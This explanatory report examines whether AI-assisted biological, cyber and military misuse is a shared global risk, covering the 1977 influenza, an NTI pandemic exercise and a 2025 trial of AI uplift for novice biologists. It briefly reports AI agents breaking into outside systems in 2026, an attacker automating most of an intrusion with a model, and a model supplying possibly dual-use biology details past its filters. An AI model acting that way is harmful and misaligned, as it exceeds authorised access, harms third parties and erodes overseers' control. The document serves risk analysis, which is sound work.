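# AI misuse in biology, cyber operations and military systems as a shared global risk

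## What makes a risk from AI shared between nations

People can use artificial intelligence to do harm, and AI systems can also do harm that nobody intended. Governments worry about both, mostly in three fields. In biology, a chatbot might help someone without training make a dangerous pathogen. In cyber operations, AI software might break into the computers that run a power grid or a hospital. In military systems, a machine's error might start a fight that no commander ordered. Many officials and researchers also argue that such harm would fall on the whole world, not only on the country where it began, so even rival states have a reason to work together against it.

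The claim that AI misuse is a risk shared between nations seems obvious when the result is a pandemic, but much less obvious when it is a power cut. Testing the claim requires a definition of shared risk that distinguishes between the two.

### Shared risks and common ones

A shared risk is a danger that can begin in one country and harm others that did not cause it and cannot prevent it through their own precautions alone.

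Ordinary fraud meets neither condition. Nearly every country has swindlers, and AI has given them better tools. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of AI-generated content in scams and blackmail as well documented, although systematic figures on how common and costly it is remain scarce. But when a swindler in Lyon takes a local shopkeeper's savings, nobody in Osaka is worse off, and France can reduce such losses with its own police and banks. Countries can copy each other's remedies, but none has to wait for another to act.

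The line between national and shared risks is not sharp. If a swindler telephones victims in France from abroad, the French police need foreign help. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, place crime by international groups among the risks that no single actor can manage effectively, and they cite agreements between the United States and China against money laundering through cryptocurrency. Cross-border fraud is therefore a shared risk, though a modest one.

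A risk can be shared without being global, since two neighbouring countries can face a danger that affects no one else. Countries can also share a risk unequally. Bengio and colleagues caution that risks may look different from one country to the next because AI adoption, infrastructure and institutions differ. For example, malicious software would do less harm in a country whose hospitals still use paper records, and a virus would do more harm where vaccines are scarce.

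### Five routes across a border

Harm can reach other countries by at least five routes, and the route largely determines who could have stopped the harm.

*Spread* is the route by which things that copy themselves cross borders. A traveller with a cold boards a plane in Madrid and infects a stranger who lands in Montreal. Some malicious software spreads similarly between computers. In both cases, the spread can continue without further action by whoever started it, and may reach their own country.

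With *common dependence*, a failure can harm several countries at once because they rely on the same system, so the harm doesn't have to spread from one country to another. When a company that processes card payments has an outage, shoppers in a dozen countries cannot pay by card because their shops all use that company. *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026) gives an example involving AI. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, warns that as AI becomes central to global banking, AI-run trading could set off a market crash unless there are adequate barriers to contain it.

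*Remote reach* is the ability to act on a distant computer over the internet. A technician in Bangalore can repair a laptop in Leeds, and an intruder can use the same kind of connection to break into it. The harm may be limited to a single target, so remote reach is a weaker reason than spread for calling a danger global.

In *diffusion*, the tool crosses the border, and the harm may come later and somewhere else. When someone publishes the design for a 3D-printed part, people can print it the same day in countries whose laws forbid it. Chan's *AI risks from non-state actors* describes an AI version called "safety arbitrage," in which a malicious user would look for the least restrictive system in either the United States or China, so strict rules in one country would do little to protect it.

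*Escalation* is the danger that an incident between armed states grows into a war that also harms other countries. If two neighbouring grain exporters exchange fire over a border post and ships stop sailing, bread becomes more expensive in countries that had no part in the quarrel. AI could cause such an incident. Chan gives the case of a non-state attacker who makes an attack appear to come from another country. The victim might then retaliate against the wrong country.

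The effects of one event can spread between nations by several routes at once. These routes also differ in what people can do afterwards. For example, a supplier can repair a failed payment system, but nobody can take back a published file.

### The systems and the people

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, where "general-purpose" means able to handle many kinds of task. Last year's frontier model may be quite ordinary today. A model on its own produces answers, while an AI agent uses tools such as a browser or a command line to pursue a task over many steps. For example, an agent with the right access can test a web server for a weakness that a chatbot could only describe.

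Most companies keep the trained parameters of their best models (the "weights", the numbers that determine what a model produces) on their own machines. Customers send requests over the internet, and the company can monitor them and close an account. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Bengio and colleagues note that such models give researchers cheap access and can be adapted to languages that large companies neglect, but that users can remove the safeguards more easily and no developer can recall a copy. They estimate that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent benchmarks. If that gap holds and developers keep publishing weights, anyone may be able to download a model within a year that matches the abilities of today's best closed models.

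Uplift is how much AI increases a person's ability to cause harm, compared with what they could do without it. In an invented example, 10 in 100 untrained people complete a laboratory task with a search engine and 14 in 100 complete it with an AI system. The uplift is 4 percentage points, so reporting only the 14% success rate would overstate AI's effect. Uplift is harder to measure in weapons research because laws and safety concerns restrict direct tests, and researchers often substitute harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones.

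Concern about uplift usually centres on non-state actors, meaning individuals, criminal groups or terrorist organisations that do not act for a government. Some governments already have laboratories and hacking units, so a chatbot adds proportionally less to what they can do. Small groups start with less capability and are harder to deter because they have no territory to lose. People fear most for critical infrastructure, the systems whose failure endangers a society, such as power, water, hospitals, payments and communications.

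Qi Haotian, a Chinese participant in the same exchange as Chan, objects to looking at uplift alone. He argues that the serious risks come from combinations, such as AI design tools for biology together with weak laboratory oversight and materials that move easily between countries. This seems right, and it means that a large uplift measured in one well-supplied laboratory does not show how much danger the same model adds elsewhere.

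### Misuse and loss of control

In deliberate misuse, a person uses AI to help cause harm they intend. In loss of control, an AI system acts outside what its operators authorised and they cannot promptly stop or correct it. Bengio and colleagues use the second term more narrowly, for scenarios in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and they judged that the systems of the time lacked the abilities for that. Their evidence ends before December 2025, so it does not cover the 2026 incidents in which AI agents entered outside systems. The broader sense is needed for those incidents because it includes an agent that breaks into a stranger's server even if its operators shut it down a few days later.

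People usually discuss AI misuse together with the risk of AI systems pursuing the wrong goals, and there are decent reasons for this. Both can involve the same abilities, since skill at finding flaws in software is as useful to a thief as to a system pursuing the wrong goal. A hospital with an intruder in its network cannot tell at first whether a person sent it. A single incident can also involve both risks, since somebody could instruct an AI system to escape oversight. Some precautions, such as limiting which networks an agent can reach, help against both.

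Misuse and loss of control require partly different remedies. The threat of prison deters some criminals but does not deter software. Screening customers makes misuse harder, but a company with no malicious customers could still lose control of a system during its own tests.

### Who has made the claim

The best-known statement that AI risks are shared is *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), from a summit the British government hosted at Bletchley Park that November. In it, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union described many AI risks as "inherently international in nature, and so … best addressed through international cooperation". The declaration attributes both intentional misuse and unintended problems of control partly to capabilities that nobody fully understands, and it singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology.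 It does not mention military AI.

The governments inferred that cooperation is the best answer to these dangers because they are international, but offered no argument for this. A danger's being international is not enough by itself to make cooperation the best answer. The governments also wrote "many risks" without saying which.

The Bletchley summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio and colleagues published the second edition in February 2026, with a panel of advisers nominated by 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union. The countries include China but not the United States. The panel gave only technical feedback, so having a nominee on it does not commit the Chinese government to the findings.

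Bengio and colleagues found strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored attackers already use AI in cyberattacks. In a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether AI has made attacks more frequent or more severe overall. Rising counts could reflect better detection, and defenders can use the same AI capabilities to find and fix flaws before attackers do.

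The biological findings are more tentative. Several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons, which is weaker evidence than showing that they would. One recent study found that models helped substantially on harmless stand-in tasks, compared with the internet alone. Earlier studies had found little or no help, but they used small samples and models that soon went out of date. Material obstacles remain, and nobody knows how much they still hold people back. Specialised AI tools for biology are a separate worry, since a survey of 375 of them found that only 3% had any safeguards. This evidence concerns what AI adds and does not establish how far the harm would spread, and the source report makes no policy recommendations.

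Scholars from the two leading AI powers have gone further. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, and Chan wrote his essay for it. In his reply, Zheng Lefeng called AI security risks "inherently transnational and global in nature". He reasoned that AI spreads faster than any earlier strategic technology because it is cheap, easy to copy and already commercial. This argument from diffusion shows that the means of attack will be available nearly everywhere, but many local attacks with the same tool could still each cause only local harm.

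Sullivan similarly writes that terrorists might use AI against the United States, China and everyone else, through cyberattacks on infrastructure or new biological weapons. The most sweeping version of this argument may be *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) republished from *Forbes*. It argues that the major powers now recognise the same four dangers (cyber escalation, biological and chemical uplift, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators cannot control) and that the outcomes would be catastrophic for all of them at once. Their agreement is evidence of what governments fear, but governments can fear the same kind of attack even if each attack would harm only one country.

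### The argument in three steps

The case for treating these dangers as a shared global risk depends on three claims: the harm would be global, AI makes it more likely, and coordination between nations would make it less likely. Any one of these claims could be false even if the other two are true.

The last two steps compare probabilities of a particular disaster over the next ten years. Let *p*₀ be the probability if nobody had AI to help cause it, *p*₁ the probability with AI as it is and each country taking its own precautions, and *p*₂ the probability with AI and with countries coordinating. The second step is the claim that *p*₁ is greater than *p*₀, and the third is the claim that *p*₂ is less than *p*₁. Neither inequality measures how large the disaster would be or how many countries it would reach. Those questions belong to the first step and need different evidence, mostly from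 past outbreaks and failures.

A natural influenza pandemic satisfies the first step without involving AI. AI-assisted fraud may well satisfy the second step but not the first. A dangerous open-weight model that people everywhere have already downloaded could satisfy both, even though coordination could do little about that particular model.

The third step should compare coordination with what countries and companies would do anyway, but people tend to compare it with doing nothing. If a software supplier fixes a flaw for all its customers within a week, a treaty about that flaw adds nothing. "Coordination" can also mean something fairly limited. Bucknall and colleagues use it for parties that acknowledge a common view or pursue the same goal separately and in parallel, and reserve "collaboration" for joint work. Parallel rules might be enough to prevent safety arbitrage if each side applies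 them, but checking that is hard. Michael O'Hanlon, another contributor to the Brookings–Tsinghua exchange, observes that biological laboratories and computers lack the large, distinctive physical footprint that made other kinds of arms control easier.

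## How the 1977 influenza spread from one region to the world

In May 1977 Chinese researchers found an H1N1 influenza virus at almost the same time in Tientsin, Liaoning and Jilin, in the north-east of the country. H1N1 had circulated among people until 1957 and then disappeared. The Soviet Union was the first country to report the virus to the World Health Organization (WHO), so people called it the Russian flu. *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate* (Rozo and Gronvall, 2015) reports that the virus reached an air force base at Upper Heyford in England in January 1978 and the US Air Force Academy in Colorado in February. At the academy, 3,280 cadets, 76% of the total, fell ill within nine days, and the academy suspended all training.

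The virus spread for months before other governments heard of it officially. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, date the Soviet report to September 1977 and the Chinese reports to May 1978, a year after the first cases. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* puts the Soviet report in December, which fits better with its date of 1 November for the first patient identified in Russia. Earlier pandemic strains had replaced their predecessors, but according to *Adaptation of influenza viruses to human airway receptors*, the returning H1N1 strain kept circulating alongside H3N2, the dominant type at the time.

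AI played no part in starting this epidemic, so the case is relevant only to the first step of the argument, whether harm that begins in one place can reach the whole world.

### Where the virus had been

The 1977 strain hardly differed from its ancestors. Influenza viruses change as they pass from person to person, so twenty years of unnoticed spread should have altered it. Rozo and Gronvall compared one of its surface proteins with those of older strains and found the closest matches in samples taken in Albany, Rome and Missouri between 1948 and 1951. Only four of the protein's 566 amino acids differed. *The re-emergence of H1N1 influenza virus in 1977* (2010) also describes a strain missing decades of evolution, which suggests that it came from a laboratory freezer.

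The natural explanations for the virus's return are weak. Kilbourne (2006), in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, left the question of its origin open. He considered whether the virus had lain dormant in people, but nobody has found a dormant phase in influenza. An animal might have carried it almost unchanged, but he could not say which animal. He found the possibility that it came from a freezer disturbing because it implied that somebody had concealed experiments with live virus, perhaps for a vaccine.

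The timing is consistent with the 1977 virus having come from a vaccine trial. In 1976 a swine influenza virus, also H1N1, infected 230 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one, and the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population. Researchers elsewhere became interested in H1N1 vaccines too. According to *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*, a WHO meeting that April urged extreme caution with live vaccines made from the New Jersey virus, because the virus in them might spread to people or animals. The strain that spread worldwide a year later was a different H1N1, but live vaccines made from it would have posed the same danger.

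Rozo and Gronvall found records of a live H1N1 vaccine being mass-produced in Odessa in 1977. Many samples of the epidemic virus also had a trait typical of viruses weakened for use in vaccines. The most direct evidence is hearsay, though from someone well placed to know. The Chinese virologist C. M. Chu privately told a colleague that the virus came from vaccine trials involving several thousand military recruits.

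One reason for doubt is that some samples lacked the trait. Another is that WHO ruled out a laboratory accident at the time, although it relied on assurances from the Soviet and Chinese laboratories that they had never kept H1N1 or had not worked with it for a long time. The virus also appeared in three places almost at once, which Rozo and Gronvall think makes a single laboratory accident less likely and a vaccine origin more likely. They cannot exclude deliberate release, since the Soviet Union had a huge biological weapons programme and the epidemic struck people of military age. But experts have not concluded that the programme seriously pursued influenza as a weapon.

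Dhawan and colleagues include 1977 among their confirmed laboratory outbreaks, which seems too strong when nobody has identified the laboratory. The evidence that people had preserved the virus and let it out is much better than the evidence about who did so. Rozo and Gronvall wanted to distinguish a vaccine trial from a laboratory accident because opponents of risky virus research were citing 1977 as an accident. The distinction matters little for how the virus crossed borders, since it would have spread worldwide either way.

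The disease was mild. Rozo and Gronvall put its mortality below 5 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with about 6 for ordinary seasonal influenza. Applied to the world's 4.2 billion people, that rate would mean at most about 210,000 deaths, but it comes from American records and may not hold elsewhere. Dhawan and colleagues note that global estimates vary widely. They also report that the excess deaths were largely among older people, although the virus mostly infected the young. H3N2 was also circulating, so it is hard to tell which virus caused which deaths. For comparison, Our World in Data cites an estimate of 294,000 to 518,000 respiratory deaths a year from seasonal influenza between 2002 and 2011.

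Dhawan and colleagues attribute the low mortality to the weakened virus and to immunity among older people, many of whom had been exposed to related viruses before 1957. A virus that was new to everyone could spread just as far and kill many more people.

### What a border can do

An epidemic in its early phase grows by doubling. If 100 infected travellers enter a country and cases there double every 5 days, the country has a million cases after about 66 days, because a 10,000-fold increase takes a little over 13 doublings.

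Now suppose that border checks stop 90 of the 100 travellers. The ten who get through need about 17 days to become 100 cases, and from then on the epidemic runs as it would have run without the checks. It reaches a million on day 83. If the checks stop 99 travellers, the country gains another 17 days. In general, if cases double every *T* days and the checks stop a share *b* of infected arrivals, the delay in days is

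*T* × log₂(1 / (1 − *b*)).

Infected travellers keep arriving, in numbers that grow with the epidemic abroad. If cases double every 5 days abroad as well as at home, a border that stops 90% of infected travellers lets in as many today as an open border would have let in 17 days ago. It therefore delays the epidemic at home by 17 days, the same as if the travellers had all arrived at once.

The formula fails when very few infected people get through. One or two may happen to infect nobody, and a country that admits no travellers can stay free of the disease for as long as it can maintain its isolation. Growth also slows as people become immune or change their behaviour. If each case leads on average to fewer than one other, imported cases cause only small outbreaks that die out, so a country stops an epidemic mainly by what it does inside its borders. Slower growth at home and abroad also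 makes border checks more useful. With a doubling time of 20 days instead of 5, stopping 90% of infected arrivals delays the epidemic by about 66 days.

How useful such a delay is depends on what people do with it. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, wants to have vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Its paper *New models of health-defence collaboration* cites modelling in which COVID-19 vaccines at that speed might have saved more than eight million lives. A 17-day delay would cover about a sixth of those 100 days, which is useful but far too short to wait out an epidemic.

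### Outbreaks that stayed local

In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, in the Soviet Union, after workers removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths, while witnesses spoke of about 105 deaths. The true number is unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. Dhawan and colleagues report that most of the victims lived or worked within 4 km of the plant. Inhaled anthrax kills, but it hardly ever spreads from person to person, so the outbreak ended with the people the cloud had reached.

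The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and the fear and postal disruption they caused spread much further than the infection. To infect people in a dozen countries, an attacker would have had to mail letters to each one, because recipients would not have passed the disease on to others.

These attacks and accidents with a biological weapon caused terrible but local harm. The anthrax released at Sverdlovsk was no danger to people in Paris or Beijing, though other countries had good reason to care about the accident because the plant was evidence of a forbidden weapons programme. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident only thirteen years later.

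Some outbreaks spread across a border without becoming global. In 1995 Venezuelan equine encephalitis, which mosquitoes carry, infected at least 100,000 people in Venezuela and Colombia and killed about 300. Many investigators think the virus escaped from a laboratory.

Even contagious viruses don't always spread far. The Fort Dix virus passed between soldiers but disappeared within weeks without spreading beyond the base. Of the seven laboratory-associated outbreaks that Dhawan and colleagues studied closely, only the 1977 influenza spread worldwide. So the claim that biological misuse endangers the whole world is true of agents that spread easily between people who lack immunity, but not of anthrax or of biological weapons in general.

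### The fictional pandemic at Munich

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation in Washington, ran an exercise on AI-made biological weapons at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. Fourteen senior figures from government, industry and research worked through a fictional scenario in which an extremist group uses AI biology tools to engineer a contagious virus that spreads around the world and paralyses some of the people it infects. In the scenario, 850 million people are infected and 60 million die (Euronews, 2025).

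The organisers' own account, by Severance, O’Prey and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, appeared late that year and gives the figures as 856,763,136 cases and 60,206,021 deaths. The precision comes from a computer model, and it would be a mistake to read it as confidence. The modellers took some inputs from real outbreaks. For example, they assumed at first that each infected person infects 2.4 others, based on outbreaks of a related virus in Canada and the United States in 2022. They wrote other inputs into the story:

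- One infection in ten leads to paralysis so severe that the patient needs a ventilator.
- Nobody has any immunity at the start.
- No treatment or vaccine works against the virus until a vaccine arrives on day 400.
- Every patient who needs a ventilator and does not get one dies.

The modellers also assumed global spread by starting their calculation after infections had reached countries worldwide, so their result is not evidence that such a virus would cross borders. That evidence comes from events like the spread of the 1977 influenza.

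The toll also depends on how people respond. The modellers assumed that distancing and masks cut transmission by 40% from day 30, the same reduction they estimated for COVID-19. That lowers new infections per case from 2.4 to 1.44, so the epidemic keeps growing. A cut of two-thirds, to 0.8, would have made the outbreak shrink. People might well take stricter precautions against a disease that paralyses a tenth of those it infects, or they might tire of the precautions within 400 days.

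Earlier exercises in the same series ended with different fictional tolls. NTI's 2020 exercise had more than 2 billion cases and 50 million deaths, and the exercise before Munich 2025 had 2.2 billion cases and more than 120 million deaths. The tolls differ because the organisers chose different stories, and they are not evidence of a change in the danger.

The experts in the exercise, who included the head of a DNA synthesis company and the director of a German military institute of microbiology, found the scenario plausible and worth acting on soon, though several considered it a low-probability, high-consequence event. A scripted exercise cannot show whether AI could help anyone make such a virus, which would require laboratory tests. Among possible remedies, the participants most favored checking who may use the most powerful biological design tools. They also saw a need for an official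 international forum, but had little interest in a new treaty regime.

### Shared exposure, unequal protection

COVID-19 reached nearly every country within months, and WHO later estimated that about 14.9 million more people than expected died in 2020 and 2021. Wealth did not guarantee safety, since the United States recorded more than a million deaths from the disease.

By the end of 2021, roughly three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, compared with roughly one in ten in low-income countries. The virus was spreading in both Malawi and Germany that year, but far more people in Germany had access to a vaccine.

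Hospital care is similarly uneven. For the Munich exercise, Severance and colleagues used intensive-care bed numbers to estimate that there were 21.5 ventilators per 100,000 people in the Americas and 3.1 in WHO's African region. In their scenario each patient occupies a ventilator for 28 days, so the African region could take fewer than 1,300 new ventilator patients a day for 1.16 billion people, while the Americas could take nearly 7,900 for a slightly smaller population.

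The speed of vaccination also matters. The modellers assumed 4 million doses a day worldwide, and at that rate giving everyone one dose would take more than five years. They describe this rate as close to the peak for COVID-19, but that seems far too low, since the world gave about 9 billion doses in 2021, or about 25 million a day. The error hardly affects the 60 million deaths, because the scenario ends around the time the vaccine arrives. But even at 25 million doses a day, the last people to be vaccinated would wait more than ten months for a single dose.

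Governments therefore have a stronger common interest in preventing an outbreak than in responding to one. Prevention protects everybody, but once a pandemic begins, sending doses to one country makes another wait.

### Whom the danger to one's own side deters

A government that releases a contagious virus is likely to infect its own people, which should make such weapons unattractive to states. Unlike the threat of retaliation, this deterrent works even if nobody can tell who released the virus. Nearly half a century later, investigators still cannot name a culprit for the 1977 influenza. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American expert group, thinks that methods for tracing an attack have improved since the anthrax letters but are not fully ready, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

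But neither the fear of infecting its own side nor the treaty ban stopped the Soviet Union from building contagious weapons. Its programme employed tens of thousands of scientists and worked on plague, which can pass from person to person, and Rozo and Gronvall report that a single factory could make 100 tons of each agent a year. The Soviet Union did not start a plague epidemic abroad, though it is hard to know whether fear of infection, fear of nuclear retaliation or something else held it back.

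The fear also depends on how well a state thinks it can protect itself. A government that had secretly vaccinated its army and officials, or expected to get a vaccine first, would have less to lose from an epidemic than its rivals. Severance and colleagues argue that faster vaccine development would make biological weapons less appealing because an attack would achieve less. This is probably right if the victims get the vaccine quickly, but if only the attacker has it, better vaccines could make an attack more tempting.

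None of this deters people who want a catastrophe. The fictional extremists in the Munich story welcome mass death and expect to survive it on a well-stocked rural compound. The participants compared them with Aum Shinrikyo, an apocalyptic Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons, and with al-Qaeda's programme in Afghanistan. The participants thought such groups had failed mainly because they lacked scientific expertise or because police and intelligence agencies caught them in time. On that view, AI would matter most if it could supply the missing expertise.

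## Whether AI helps novices in the laboratory, as tested in 2025

Early in 2025, AI models began to outperform specialists on written tests of the kind of expertise that those groups had lacked. For example, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities (METR, 2026). But written tests do not measure whether a novice can use the answers in a laboratory. Someone who has never grown cells in a dish may not recognise a good answer, or may understand it and still spoil the cells.

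The second step of the argument, whether AI makes a man-made epidemic more likely, depends partly on what untrained people can do in a laboratory with a chatbot's advice. One large trial has tested this.

### Eight weeks at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 153 people from the Boston area, most of them undergraduates, that ran from June to August 2025. None had more than two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

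The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions. Their tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. They received a goal and a stocked laboratory but no instructions or teacher, and they could try as often as they liked. The AI models ran without the filters that normally block some questions about biology. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

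Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five people without it (6.6%).

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group completed the step.

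The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board. The researchers registered their main measure before the trial began, so they could not have chosen it afterwards to suit a funder.

### What nine successes can show

Only nine of the 153 people completed the core sequence, which is too few to say much about a difference between the groups. One more success in the group with AI would have made the two groups' results nearly equal.

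Hong and colleagues report a risk ratio, the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, of 0.79. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data, was 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of novices succeed with the internet alone, this interval corresponds to a success rate with AI of 1.6% to 17%. The trial is therefore compatible with AI making success much rarer or more than doubling it, but a fivefold increase would be hard to reconcile with the result.

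The researchers had planned for far more successes, assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculated that, at the internet group's actual success rate, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference.

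To get more out of the data, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Given the model and the data, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies in that interval, and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. For a task that 20 in 100 novices complete without AI, the estimate implies about 28 with it, and the interval runs from 15 to 52. (Both intervals happen to end at 2.62, but the first concerns the whole core sequence and the second a single task.)

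The researchers devised the pooled analysis after the trial, so it deserves less trust than the measure they had registered, but it uses much more of the evidence. Overall, the models of mid-2025 probably gave novices some help but very probably did not transform their abilities.

An amateur working alone would probably succeed less often than the participants, who had a laboratory and materials and did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project. The effect of AI could be larger or smaller outside the trial. METR points out that many participants may be slow to learn how to use AI well, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for advice. Other developers may need months to build tools that make a new model more useful. However, participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

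AI helped novices far more when the work stayed on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. A company that measured uplift only on such tests would have expected AI to help novices in the laboratory much more than Hong and colleagues found it did.

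### Clumsy hands or bad advice

Tacit knowledge is skill that people acquire by practice and find hard to put into words. For example, an experienced biologist can see that cells are in poor health. If dangerous laboratory work depends on such skill, a chatbot with all the information in textbooks may still be of little use to a beginner.

Some of the participants' reports fit this view. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show the hand movements. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI users became less convinced that the models were useful, while the people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

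Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge, but more than half of the internet group managed it. Far fewer people succeeded at assembling DNA, which begins with choices a person can make at a desk.

The transcripts help to explain why. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), by researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, examines the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials for the DNA task had asked for the right ones, but only 12 of them succeeded. It looked as if the other 44 had the right plan but failed at the physical lab work.

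Many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and the models had often given wrong advice. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four had the right combination but the wrong method. That left 29 people with a plan that could have worked. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the 21% that the original count implied.

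As Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't show that the others would have succeeded with good advice. The people who picked a workable plan may also have been more capable, in which case 41% is too high for novices in general. But the result still weakens the trial as evidence for tacit knowledge, since much of the failure came before participants needed any manual skill.

How long the result will hold depends partly on whether novices failed because of bad advice or clumsiness. Developers can correct bad advice by releasing a better model, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with poorly worded questions. Clumsiness is harder to fix with a chatbot, but automation may make manual skill less necessary. In a review of trends, the Nuclear Threat Initiative describes automated laboratories, including some that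 run experiments to order for distant customers, as removing the need for years of practical training.

### The models since then

Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still treated uplift studies with more advanced models as future work.

Trials of whether AI helps novices in the laboratory are slow. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, and four people worked on it for more than a year, according to METR's account by one of the people who ran it. Companies released four new frontier models while the participants were in the laboratory. The account proposes running a new trial about every six months and testing several models together. That seems sensible, since companies rarely wait more than a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

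For now, the public depends largely on what developers report about their own models. Anthropic sorts the danger from chemical and biological weapons into two levels, CB-1 and CB-2. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use previously developed weapons that might cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons.

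Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had probably crossed the first threshold. It described the catastrophic risk with filters and other safeguards in place as "very low but not negligible". In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons.

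A well-resourced group can hire experienced laboratory workers, so the difficulties that stopped the Boston novices may hardly slow it down. METR considers trials with teams of experts essential but much harder to run, partly because success is harder to define in original research than in an established procedure. No published trial on the scale of the Boston one tests Anthropic's claim about well-resourced groups.

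Independent tests of judgement suggest that the newest models still have serious weaknesses. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave AI agents the records of 20 real projects in drug discovery and genomics and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. Their choices improved with a one-sentence hint, so they seem to have had the relevant knowledge but not applied it unprompted. The test is small and was run by the company that devised it. It also scores each agent against one laboratory's decisions, so an agent could lose marks for a different but sensible choice.

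Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that testing a general-purpose agent and a specialised biological design program separately may miss abilities they have together. A beginner who could not operate such a program might be able to ask an agent to do it.

### Scientists among the suspects

In September 2026 Anthropic reported for the first time on people whose use of its models could have supported biological weapons development. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports five biological cases. The company banned accounts and strengthened its safeguards. None of these cases involved its Mythos-class models.

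The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the users were scientists and that Anthropic could not tell whether their purpose was legitimate. Vaccine research can look much like weapons research. The company erred on the side of caution because missing a real plot could have severe consequences.

In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit*, Nathan Paxton describes how Anthropic made these judgements. It considered technical signs, such as whether the work involved a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. It also considered the user's country, the standing of their institution and whether they were hiding who or where they were. These clues are reasonable, but a legitimate researcher at an obscure institute could easily match several.

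In at least one case, Claude gave the user information and the filters did not intervene, because the research could plausibly have had a peaceful purpose. Headlines about blocked requests are therefore also not quite accurate. The five cases show that real use raises decisions about what to filter and which accounts to ban. They are weak evidence that anybody was building a weapon, and they provide almost no evidence about novices.

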